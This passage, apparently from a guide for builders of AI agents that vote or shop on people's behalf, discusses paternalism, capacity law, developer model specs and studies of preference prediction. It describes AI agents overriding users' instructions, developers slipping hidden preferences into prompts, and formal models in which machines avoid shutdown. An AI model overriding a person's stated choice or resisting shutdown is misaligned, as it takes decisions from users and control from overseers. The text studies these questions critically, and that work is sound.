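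Montanaro distinguishes the people someone claims to represent from the people who authorize that person and can hold them to account. The musician Bono, for example, claims to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but looks to the more than seven million members of his organization, ONE, for authorization. If the two groups are mostly different people, Montanaro thinks we can ask whether the relationship is paternalistic. Bono may still do a lot of good for the people he speaks for, but not in a recognizably democratic way. She still wants to call such figures representatives, because the word reminds them that they owe something to the people they speak for and not only to their donors.

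According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the philosopher Wendy Salkin's account, an audience can turn someone into a group's informal representative by treating their statements as the group's, relying on them for information about what the group wants, or inviting them to stand in for it. The person may not know this is happening, or may not want it. Salkin insists that this is not authorization. An audience can give someone influence that nobody in the group agreed to.

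Both accounts help with a digital twin built without its subject's knowledge. Suppose a heat pump installer buys data about the people in Irene's building, builds a twin of each, and tells the committee that 70% of the residents would support the project after reading the engineer's report. The committee starts quoting the figure as the residents' view.

In Montanaro's terms, the installer claims to speak for the residents, but no one has authorized the twins except the installer, which paid for them and can switch them off. Bono's members might care about the people he speaks for, whereas the installer wants to sell heat pumps. Montanaro argues in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* that people can exercise self-determination by accepting or rejecting the claims others make on their behalf, but Irene can't reject the installer's claim because she has never heard it.

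Salkin's account shifts attention to the committee, which gave the twins their influence by relying on them. She would let an audience treat someone as a group's spokesperson only if four conditions hold:

- The audience can reasonably believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group.
- The person is willing to do it.
- The group has authorized the person or would do so.
- Nothing else counts against it, or the audience has a good answer to whatever does.

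The words "or would do so" seem to allow hypothetical consent, but Salkin's test governs whom an audience may listen to, and listening to a spokesperson is a much smaller step than letting one cast a vote. Her test also assumes that the spokesperson can be willing or unwilling. A twin can be neither, so we would have to ask whether the company behind it is willing, and it is usually all too willing. The installer's twins probably fail the test anyway, because the committee has no evidence that they are accurate and residents who learned of them might well object. The committee also doesn't need to guess, because it could put a questionnaire under every door.

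On 9 September 2026, the British Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposed the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill. According to Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, it would ban creating a digital twin of a person without their explicit consent. Her provisional definition covers digital replicas that simulate a person's appearance or cognitive performance and have characteristics such as personality, values or preferences. Consent would have to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and children under thirteen could not give it. She also plans exemptions, including for educational research and for people who have died.

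The bill's long title, on the UK Parliament's page for the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), refers to regulating software that models a person's preferences or behaviours, and to new rights for individuals, but doesn't mention a ban. This wording would easily cover Marek's shopping agent, which predicts his orders without imitating him, but Onwurah's definition might not. As of 10 September, the bill had passed only its first reading, and UK Parliament listed the second for 13 November. Howse (2026) reported in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* that the bill was unlikely to become law without government support.

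Even if Parliament passed it, consent to a twin would not by itself authorize the twin to represent anyone. Irene might let a shop model her taste in furniture but be appalled to find the model speaking for her at a meeting. A builder needs one permission to create the twin and another for each role it takes on.

### Two masters

Even a system that Irene has carefully authorized doesn't act on her authority alone. The developer of its language model trained it to refuse certain requests and wrote rules for how it should treat users. The company that sells the voting agent adds its own instructions within the developer's limits. Irene's mandate applies only within the limits both companies set. So some of the authority behind her vote comes from two companies, and neither Irene nor any public body gave it to them.

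Human representatives also work within limits that their clients didn't set. A lawyer may not lie to a court, whatever the client wants. But courts and professional bodies enforce that rule, and the client can look it up. Irene can learn the limits on her agent only if both companies publish them.

Some limits are easier to defend than others. Suppose the developer has trained the model never to vote for an eviction. If the system tells Irene so in time, she can go to the meeting and vote herself, so she loses a service but keeps her vote. But if the company has told the agent to favour its business partners whenever two bids look equally good, the agent uses her vote for somebody else's purposes. Her permission doesn't cover that, because she didn't know about it.

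Idealization makes this second kind of interference hard to spot, because the company's preference can enter as an assumption about what informed people want. A single line in a prompt, such as "residents who understand heating usually prefer heat pumps", could change the vote, and the company could still say it was following Irene's wishes.

The companies' influence also grows with the number of users. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes while they cannot shape yours, and points out that software concentrates it. His example is COMPAS, a program that helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Similarly, a developer could change votes in every cooperative that uses its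 model by making the model give more weight to long-term savings.

Lazar holds that anyone who governs others when the stakes are high must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they have proper authority. A voting agent in one building hardly governs anybody, but a model that casts votes in ten thousand buildings might. Its authority would then have to come from the public, because Irene cannot consent for her neighbours.

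For a single user, the builder can at least show who decided what. The mandate that Irene signs should list separately what she, the company and the developer have each decided. If a company rule conflicts with her instruction, the system should decline to vote and tell her in time to vote herself, and it should never cast a different vote in her name.

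## Decide when a stated wish may be overridden

A system might not follow Irene's instruction because it conflicts with a company rule or because it looks bad for her. A mandate that permits overrides needs a rule for when to use them. If the mandate doesn't mention overrides, the builder still has to decide what the system does when an instruction seems harmful.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may argue with a man who is about to do something foolish, or beg him to stop, but they may not force him.

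Mill's best-known exception is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The exception is narrow. When the bridge is merely risky, only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth it, so others should warn him and let him go. (Mill left out children, and people too delirious, excited or absorbed to think.)

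The American philosopher Joel Feinberg addressed cases like this most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended soft paternalism, which permits interference with a self-harming choice only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. He rejected hard paternalism, which permits interference even with a voluntary choice. He also argued that the graver and less reversible the harm, the surer others should be that the person really chose it.

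In one of Feinberg's examples, a patient asks for a drug that his doctor believes will harm him. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he and the doctor disagree about a fact, and a soft paternalist can side with the doctor. If he accepts that it will harm him but thinks the pleasure is worth it, only a hard paternalist can justify stopping him. Similarly, Marek might order cigarettes because he thinks his lungs are clear, or he might have read the scan results and want to smoke anyway.

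The man on the bridge lacks a fact that defeats his own purpose in crossing. Irene is in his position if she wants to keep her costs down and has misread a yearly levy as a monthly one. She is not in his position merely because she skipped the engineer's report, since she knows she is refusing a levy and just hasn't heard the best case for paying it. The builder of an idealizing system will be tempted to call every override soft, since the person always lacked some information. By that standard hardly any choice is voluntary, because people vote, shop and marry every day without reading some relevant report.

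Two other features of Mill's example count against most overrides by software. Nobody had time to warn the man, but a system that can cast a vote can nearly always send a message first. The rescuer also only stops the man, whereas an agent that replaces Marek's cigarettes with patches imposes an alternative as well.

### Steps short of an override

An agent that thinks Marek's midnight order is a mistake can try several things instead of overriding it. This table lists them from least to most intrusive, though a careless builder can turn any of them into an override.

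| Step | What the agent does | How it can become an override |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Checks that he meant to order a carton | It asks so many times that he gives up |
| Inform | Offers to show him his scan results | It shows him only the alarming half |
| Warn | Tells him it thinks the order is a mistake, and why | It exaggerates the danger |
| Delay | Holds the order until noon and tells him so | The shop sells out in the meantime |
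| Decline | Refuses to place the order and tells him at once | He has no other way to buy |
| Override | Orders patches | It already is one |

The best step depends on what the agent thinks has gone wrong. If Marek may have tapped the button twice, it should ask. If he hasn't seen his scan results, it should offer them. Mill approved of warning labels on poisons for a similar reason, since he thought a buyer couldn't wish not to know that the contents were poisonous. (Marek may well wish not to know about his lungs, so the agent should offer the results and not insist.)

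If the agent suspects that the late hour or the wine has affected Marek's judgment, a delay is a fair test. If he repeats the order at noon, it is clearly his. Feinberg's definition allows this kind of temporary check, but not repeated delays until Marek gives the answer the agent hoped for.

If a refusal would come too late for the person to act without the agent, the agent should usually do as the person said. Declining to buy cigarettes for Marek matters little, because he can walk to a shop. A refusal by Irene's system an hour before the ballot closes is much more serious, because she may not have time to vote without it.

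### What the law requires of people who decide for others

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions on behalf of adults who cannot decide for themselves. Under the Act, adults are presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. An unwise decision is not enough to show that a person is unable to decide, and nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable help to make the decision has failed.

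The Act's test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The test draws partly on a 1994 case in which a patient with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. The judge found that he understood his situation well enough to decide, and barred the hospital from operating without his consent.

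By this standard, Irene's builder has no grounds for overriding her. She can understand the engineer's report but hasn't read it. If she found it too technical, the Act's approach would be to explain it in plain language, and to consider deciding for her only if that failed. An AI agent that followed the same principles could explain, remind and warn, but it could not treat Marek's order as evidence that he needs a guardian.

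The case is harder when the person really cannot decide. Suppose Irene has a stroke a week before the ballot and can no longer understand it or communicate about it. Her system still has her "no" on record and still predicts a "yes". Lawyers have three main standards for deciding for someone in her condition.

**Substituted judgment**, which is common in American law, requires the decision-maker to choose as the person would have chosen if able. It dates back to at least 1816, when Lord Eldon, the English Lord Chancellor, let relatives of a mentally ill man receive money from his surplus income because the man would probably have given it to them himself.

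This lets Irene's representative imagine her with the capacity she has lost, but it doesn't permit serving an idealized wish. She was capable when she said no. Her representative has no reason to imagine that she had also done an hour's reading, unless something has happened since that would clearly have changed her mind, such as the city offering to pay the levy.

Courts have sometimes gone much further in imagining what a person would want. In the *Saikewicz* case of 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts considered whether a 67-year-old man with leukaemia, who had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life, should have chemotherapy. The court asked what he would decide if he were competent, but took his present and future incompetence into account, and approved withholding the treatment. The decision may have been kind. But no competent version of this man had ever existed,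 so presenting the choice as his looks very like the impersonation Berlin complained about.

**Best interests** is the standard in the Mental Capacity Act. The decider must consider the person's past and present wishes, especially any they wrote down while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced their decision. In a 2013 case about a gravely ill hospital patient, the Supreme Court judge Lady Hale said the purpose is to see the matter from the patient's point of view, although the patient's wishes need not prevail. Irene's decider could therefore vote yes because heat pumps would leave her better off, but would need a good reason to override her written no. The decider also could not claim that Irene had cast the vote.

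The third standard comes from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which in 2014 called on governments to stop making best-interests decisions for disabled adults. The committee rejects capacity tests like the one in the English Act and wants governments to offer people support in making their own decisions. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, whoever decides for them should act on the **best interpretation of will and preferences**. The committee also says that people have a right to take risks and make mistakes.

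The committee allows interpretation only as a last resort, even though language models are good at interpreting scattered evidence about a person. Even then, the agent should be interpreting the will Irene has, not the will she would have after some improvement, and her refusal is the best evidence of the will she has. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed a reading that would give an agent more room. He takes a person's "will" to be their deep and fairly stable commitments, which take priority over a passing preference that conflicts with them. This reading would fit Marek's case if he had been committed for years to giving up smoking. But someone would have to decide which of his wishes were the deep ones, and no one can tell which from his behaviour.

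Whichever standard applied, an English court wouldn't let Irene's system make the decision. Under the Act, only an adult or, for property and money, a trust corporation can hold a lasting power of attorney. The system could supply evidence about her wishes, and the value of that evidence would depend on its accuracy. The Act also does not let anyone vote in a public election or referendum on behalf of a person who lacks capacity, however well they know what that person would have chosen. This rule doesn't cover a cooperative's ballot, but the cooperative's members could adopt the same one.

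### The formal case for disobedience

The law begins by presuming that people should decide for themselves. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) first examines what people lose when they do. In its model, a human repeatedly gives a robot an order, and each time the robot chooses whether to follow it. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. The human makes mistakes, though worse orders are less likely than better ones, as in the noisy-choice model. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human values, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

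The extra value the robot can expect to achieve in this way, compared with following the order, is its autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)]

Here R is the value of an outcome to the human and E is the expected value. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, and that it will obey every order only if the human never makes a mistake. Over time, it learns to follow only the right orders. An erratic human eventually gains more from such a robot than a reliable human does, but has to wait longer because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human values.

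In Marek's case, the proof covers a robot that has seen him order his usual brand a hundred times and concludes that his one order for menthols was a slip. It doesn't extend to the nicotine patches because, like the theory of assistance games, it assumes that the human already knows what matters to them. The proof also gives no weight to the human's being disobeyed, and it doesn't allow the robot to ask.

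The proof also requires the robot's model of the human to be right. Suppose the ballot gives Irene three options: keep the gas boilers, postpone the decision, or install heat pumps. Her system scores options only on running costs and emissions. It gives the boilers −1 on both, postponement 0 on both, and heat pumps 1 on both. If the two weights add up to more than zero, heat pumps win, and if they add up to less, the boilers win. No weights put postponement ahead of both. Irene plans to sell her flat in March, so she tells the system to postpone. The system classes her order as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

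In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot obeyed less than it should have when its model omitted features the human cared about, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. A builder who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many considerations rather than too few.

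They also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken by itself, fits its model. If the orders often don't fit, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Irene's system could run the same check on her first ten ballots. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

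Several of the same researchers reached a compatible result about shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine is safer if it is uncertain about its objective, because a person's decision to switch it off then gives it information about that objective. Ryan Carey (2018) showed limits to this by using the model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* to construct cases in which a programmer's error about the possible rewards removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command.

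In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and five co-authors dropped another assumption, that the human knows everything the machine knows. Without it, even a machine helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. An idealizing system works under these conditions, since it has read the report and Irene hasn't. In their model, more communication never leaves the pair worse off, but limited communication can make the machine defer less.

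### What one override has to achieve

None of these models puts a price on being overridden, or compares overriding someone with asking them. A small invented example does both. Suppose Irene's system considers changing her no to a yes. If it is right that she would be better off, she gains 10. If it is wrong, she loses 30, because she can't easily get out of the levy. Being overridden costs her another 5 either way. Following her instruction is worth 0. If p is the chance that the system is right, an override is worth

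10p − 30(1 − p) − 5 = 40p − 35

This is above zero only if p is greater than 35/40, or 87.5%. If Irene didn't mind being overridden, the threshold would be 75%. If being overridden in itself made her worse off by 10 or more, there would be nothing to gain from overriding her, even if the system were never wrong.

At 95% accuracy, the override is worth 3. If the builder assumes 95% accuracy but the true figure is 80%, the override is worth −3. The builder would keep recording a gain with every override while the members lost.

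An overall accuracy figure can mislead even if it is correct. Suppose 400 members give instructions, 20 mistaken and 380 sound, and the system judges 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 19 of the mistakes but also disagrees with 19 of the sound instructions. It is therefore right in only half of its disagreements with members, and the average override is worth −15. The p in the formula has to be measured on cases where the system and the person disagree.

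Now suppose the system can first send Irene the report and ask her. She loses 1 in time and attention, but gains 10 if she would be better off with a yes and changes her mind. Let s be the share of people better off with a yes who change their minds, and assume that nobody switches by mistake. At 95% accuracy, asking is worth 9.5s − 1. Overriding her is worth 3, so it is better than asking only if s is less than 4/9.5, or about 42%.

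The calculation therefore supports overriding people when most of those who would gain from agreeing still refuse after the system has asked them. If they refuse because they never opened the message, the builder has asked badly and should try a one-page summary or a phone call. But overriding people who have read the report and still say no is hard paternalism.

In the sum, these informed refusers count as better off with a yes only because "right" here means right about their welfare. If it meant right about what they would want once informed, each informed refusal would show that the prediction was wrong. With a system that was right 95% of the time in that sense, nearly everyone would switch once informed, and asking would be worth about 8.5. An idealizing system that has to override informed people is therefore no longer serving their idealized wishes.

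Changing the numbers can't settle whether hard paternalism is legitimate, because we can only do the calculation if we already assume that somebody may weigh Irene's gains and losses on her behalf. The calculation can still rule out overrides. If Irene has permitted them, the system should make only those that score higher than both obeying her and asking her. If she hasn't, a large positive result is a good reason to ring her and ask.

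### The rules developers publish

A builder who uses a commercial language model also inherits its developer's view of these questions. Anthropic, for example, wants its Claude models to attend to what people ask for, the goals behind the request, their unstated standards, their autonomy and their wellbeing (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, *Claude's Constitution*, 2026).

Respecting autonomy means respecting people's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". For example, when a user mentions that their boss will fire them if the code doesn't work, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to bring it up. In this example,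 concern for the user's long-term good affects what Claude talks about but doesn't change the task the user set.

For Marek, this means warning him and then getting him the carton of cigarettes, since the risk to his lungs is presumably his to take. Irene's case is less clear because her vote also affects her neighbours' heating. Their interest could justify a rule about what members may vote for, but it wouldn't justify changing her vote and presenting the result as hers.

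OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

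Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the updated spec warning that if a model privately decides what someone "really" wants, it substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. It may raise these points, for example with someone about to send an angry email, but it may not act on a prediction of the user's eventual choice as though the user had already made it.

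Irene's builder did this with the yes vote. The rule would presumably still let a system act on her idealized wishes if she had asked it to, because the system would then be following her own decision.

In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI in the position of judging moral questions on a very broad scale. Its models therefore follow a chain of command. A few hard rules, mostly against contributing to serious harm or breaking the law, bind both users and developers, and the rest are defaults that people can change. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should provide the plan without first making the user justify the venture.

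Mowshowitz sums up the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. A voting agent would face a hard case if a member's instruction was probably based on a misreading and the agent couldn't reach the member with an hour left before the deadline.

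Both companies would have a model raise concerns and then comply in ordinary cases, but they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and accept that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Judgment may help when the contractor goes bankrupt on the morning of the vote. OpenAI's bar on treating forecasts as decisions is easier to enforce, because an auditor can search the records for votes that differ from the member's instruction. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so a builder has to test the finished agent with instructions that look unwise to see whether it carries them out.

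### Guidance that people have asked for

Some researchers want AI systems to do more for people's long-term good than warn them and then comply. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare a good AI agent to a lawyer or doctor, whom clients consult for superior judgment while keeping the final choice. They call this "scaffolded autonomy".

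They think the danger of paternalism depends on who sets the goals. In "consented guidance", users authorize a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals. In "technocratic imposition", someone else defines or enforces those goals. People should be able to choose a system that follows every instruction or one that holds them to their long-term aims. On this view, an agent that blocks cigarettes because Marek asked it to is providing consented guidance, even when he objects in the moment. If his insurer set the conditions, the same agent would be a case of technocratic imposition.

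Some of the paper's technical suggestions are harder to reconcile with this distinction. Laukkonen and colleagues propose training data that would teach models, when needed, to resist short-term preferences that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals. The word "stated" helps because it ties the resistance to something the user has said. But "resist" could mean anything from a warning to an override, and people can have a goal without asking anyone to enforce it. Many people who say they want to save more, for example, would be angry if their bank blocked a holiday booking.

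Another suggestion is that an agent's memory could rank a person's long-term projects and reflective values above impulsive requests, but this could produce overrides that nobody notices. If the agent files Marek's midnight orders under "impulsive", it may stop treating them as things he wants, and then it won't count ordering patches instead as disobedience. Marek would need to be able to see and change how the agent classifies his requests. The agent should also log an override whenever it acts against an order, however it has classified that order.

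Laukkonen and colleagues leave open the central question of when an AI system may, for the sake of a person's longer-term flourishing, constrain, redirect or resist what that person says they want, and who has the standing to define flourishing. But one measure they suggest bears on the answer. It counts an agent as successful if it helps a user complete a task while building the skills to do it alone later. An agent that silently corrects Irene's vote fails by this measure even when the correction is right, while one that sends her two clear pages about the levy might pass, even in years when she reads them and votes no.

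## Measure how well the system predicts the person, and what it puts in place of their view

In the hypothetical calculation for Irene's ballot, overriding her was worthwhile only if the system was right in more than 87.5% of the cases where it disagreed with her. The easiest way for a builder to check whether a real system comes near such a figure is to compare its predictions with what people actually say and choose.

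### Predicting what people say

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested predictions of policy choices with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. A website showed 267 volunteers pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes and asked which they preferred, producing 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. Six language models learned from half the volunteers and then predicted the choices of the other half. The best four were right 69% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, they also beat the simple rule that left-wing people choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people choose Bolsonaro's.

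But the models had only details such as each volunteer's age, sex, education and political orientation, and none of their earlier choices. Volunteers with the same details got the same predictions, so the result doesn't show that a model can tell Irene from a neighbour who shares hers. All six models, which are now old and include GPT-3.5 Turbo, made better predictions for left-leaning and college-educated volunteers.

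A model may predict a person only slightly better when it has much more data about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a language model to build digital twins of Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put 19 new studies to both the people and their twins. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 means that twin and person always gave the same answer. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given nothing about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The twins were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher or lower answers than others, but the average correlation with people's answers was still only 0.20. Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results.

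The twins' answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the people they stood for. The twins also knew more than those people did, answering factual questions perfectly, and tended to choose as a careful reasoner would. The extra knowledge came from the model, and nothing in the study suggests that Irene would answer as her twin does if she had that knowledge too. The study therefore doesn't support treating the twin as an idealized Irene, though a builder might be tempted to sell it as one.

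People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this noise limits how accurate any twin can be. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which similar twins were 72% accurate. That was 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers, so people matched themselves only about 82% of the time. A builder should ask some people the same question twice and report their consistency beside the system's score.

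Votes for a candidate are easier to predict, presumably because they depend largely on ideology. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of real voters from three American presidential elections, and both named the right candidate about 85% of the time. Yet for some groups the predicted vote share was wrong by 10 points or more, because the errors within a group favored the same candidate. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't help, since it kept making the same mistake. Telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. A builder can't know in advance which personal details will help, since removing gender from the profiles cut Claude's worst error for a gender group by 42%, while removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%.

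### Judging a representative by results

Jarrett and colleagues defined a faithful representative as one whose participation leads to equally good results, and turned that definition into a measurement. The tester lists the decision procedures and the ways of valuing results that matter, then looks for the largest gap between the expected value of the person's own participation and that of the representative's. The result depends heavily on this list. In a ballot of 400 members, Irene's vote almost never changes the outcome, so a system that flipped a coin in her name would pass if the tester considered only that ballot, but fail if the list also included a committee of three.

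Something similar happened in their experiment. Groups of three to five British participants gave opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a common statement, and the participants criticized the draft. The researchers trained models to write these criticisms in a person's name. When the trained models replaced one participant, or all of them, the estimated value of the final statement hardly fell. But when a model replaced only one participant, a separate comparison of the final statements found little difference between trained and untrained models, probably because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. A test based on results can therefore be least sensitive for people with unusual views, who may most need a good representative.

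The values in this experiment came from another model that estimated how much each participant would agree with the statement. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling a representative faithful, and that they had not tested it. They also intended their representatives for simulations, not as substitutes for people who are accountable for their decisions.

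### Relatives who choose for patients

Medicine has compared predictions with people's answers for longer, because the legal standard for relatives is often to choose as the patient would have. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, the figure cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than legally assigned next of kin.

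It is unclear whether surrogates predict patients' wishes better after discussing them beforehand. The review found no significant benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, but it includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, the conversations may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

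Even these percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted their answers with 96% accuracy. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who said yes for everybody would have scored 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it, and those five are the important cases for a system that overrides people. Researchers correct for lopsided answers with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. Here it was only 0.18.

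Surrogates also bring in their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the usual proposal for giving surrogates statistical help to Annette Rid and David Wendler, who suggested in 2014 that surveys could show which treatments people of a given age, religion, education and so on tend to want. A newer version, the personalized patient preference predictor, would train a language model on the patient's own messages and other digital traces. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea for cases where no treatment is medically best and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks.

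Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's messages contain real evidence of a preference, the family and doctors can read them, and that otherwise the model falls back on what similar people want, while its output sounds specific to the patient. Likewise, if Irene once wrote to the committee that she would pay any levy that cut her bills, the system could quote that message instead of predicting her view. The objection is weaker when the evidence consists of small hints in ten thousand messages, which no relative has time to read, though the family then can't easily check the prediction either.

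As late as June 2026, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* noted that research had not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. It also called surrogates no more reliable than chance, which is more consistent with the kappa values from the stroke study than with the 68%.

### What a trustee puts in place of the person's view

In October 2025, Fulay and colleagues published *From Delegates to Trustees*, an experiment that gives some idea of where a system gets its answer when it departs from what a person says. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, including 39 Democrats and 36 Republicans. Four models then voted on each voter's behalf on ten contested policies, such as more immigration, and five on which experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccination for school. Every policy also appeared in an opposite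 wording.

In the delegate version, a model read the biography and answered a question such as "How would this person vote on the given issue?" In the trustee version, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One formula covered six periods of five years:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

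Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. If α is 1, all six periods count equally, and the smaller α is, the less the later ones count. The other formula used one short-term and one long-term score:

U(α) = αu(short) + (1 − α)u(long)

Either way, the trustee voted yes if U was higher for yes than for no. (As printed, a high α favours the long term in the first formula and the short term in the second. The paper averages both at the same α, which makes sense only if the researchers reversed one of them in their code.)

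The weight an AI trustee gives the long term can decide its vote. Claude predicted that Maria, an invented Republican who looks after her elderly parents, would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. With equal weights both votes score 62.5, so Claude votes yes for her if the long term gets more than half the weight. A real user could at least choose that weight herself.

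For Margaret, an invented Republican in poor health, the weight made no difference because GPT-4o scored a state pension for everyone over 65 as better for her in both the short and the long term. Its reasoning covered her income and medical costs. It didn't mention taxes, or the belief in self-reliance that had led it to predict she would say no when it acted as her delegate.

The researchers also asked each model, without any biography, whether a policy would benefit society as a whole, and called the answer the model's default. This table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that default when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

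| Votes on contested policies | Delegate agrees with default | Trustee agrees with default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |

Most of the movement came from Republican profiles. Agreement with the default also rose more among lower earners, from 54% to 76% for voters earning under $50,000, compared with 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

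On the policies with an expert consensus, the same movement looks like an improvement. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles agreed with the experts 87% of the time, up from 68%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which, as a trustee, voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases and to keep them low in 100% when the wording was reversed. Voting yes to both proposals can't be in anybody's long-term interest. GPT-4o's move towards its default mostly persisted when the wordings were reversed.

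We should be careful with both halves of the result. GPT-4o invented the voters, so nobody knows whether the delegate predicted them correctly, and the invented Republicans may be more stereotypical than real ones. The models are also several generations old. On the consensus policies, the models' defaults already matched the experts' position in 39 of 40 cases, so a trustee that ignored the evidence and voted for the model's opinion would have looked almost perfectly informed.

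The results on contested policies are ambiguous too. The default question was about society, while the trustee's scores were about one voter. A universal pension might leave most of these voters better off, so some of the agreement may reflect a sound estimate of their welfare, which the experiment can't separate from bias.

There seems to be no published replication with real voters. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) has a related design. It compares the actual votes of 7,337 survey respondents with the party that Gemini 3 Flash recommends to them, and with the party closest to their views according to expert ratings. The match based on expert ratings is a benchmark that doesn't depend on the model's opinion. But it shows which party fits the views people already hold, and some of those views may rest on mistakes that an idealizing system is supposed to correct.

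### An idealized wish has no answer key

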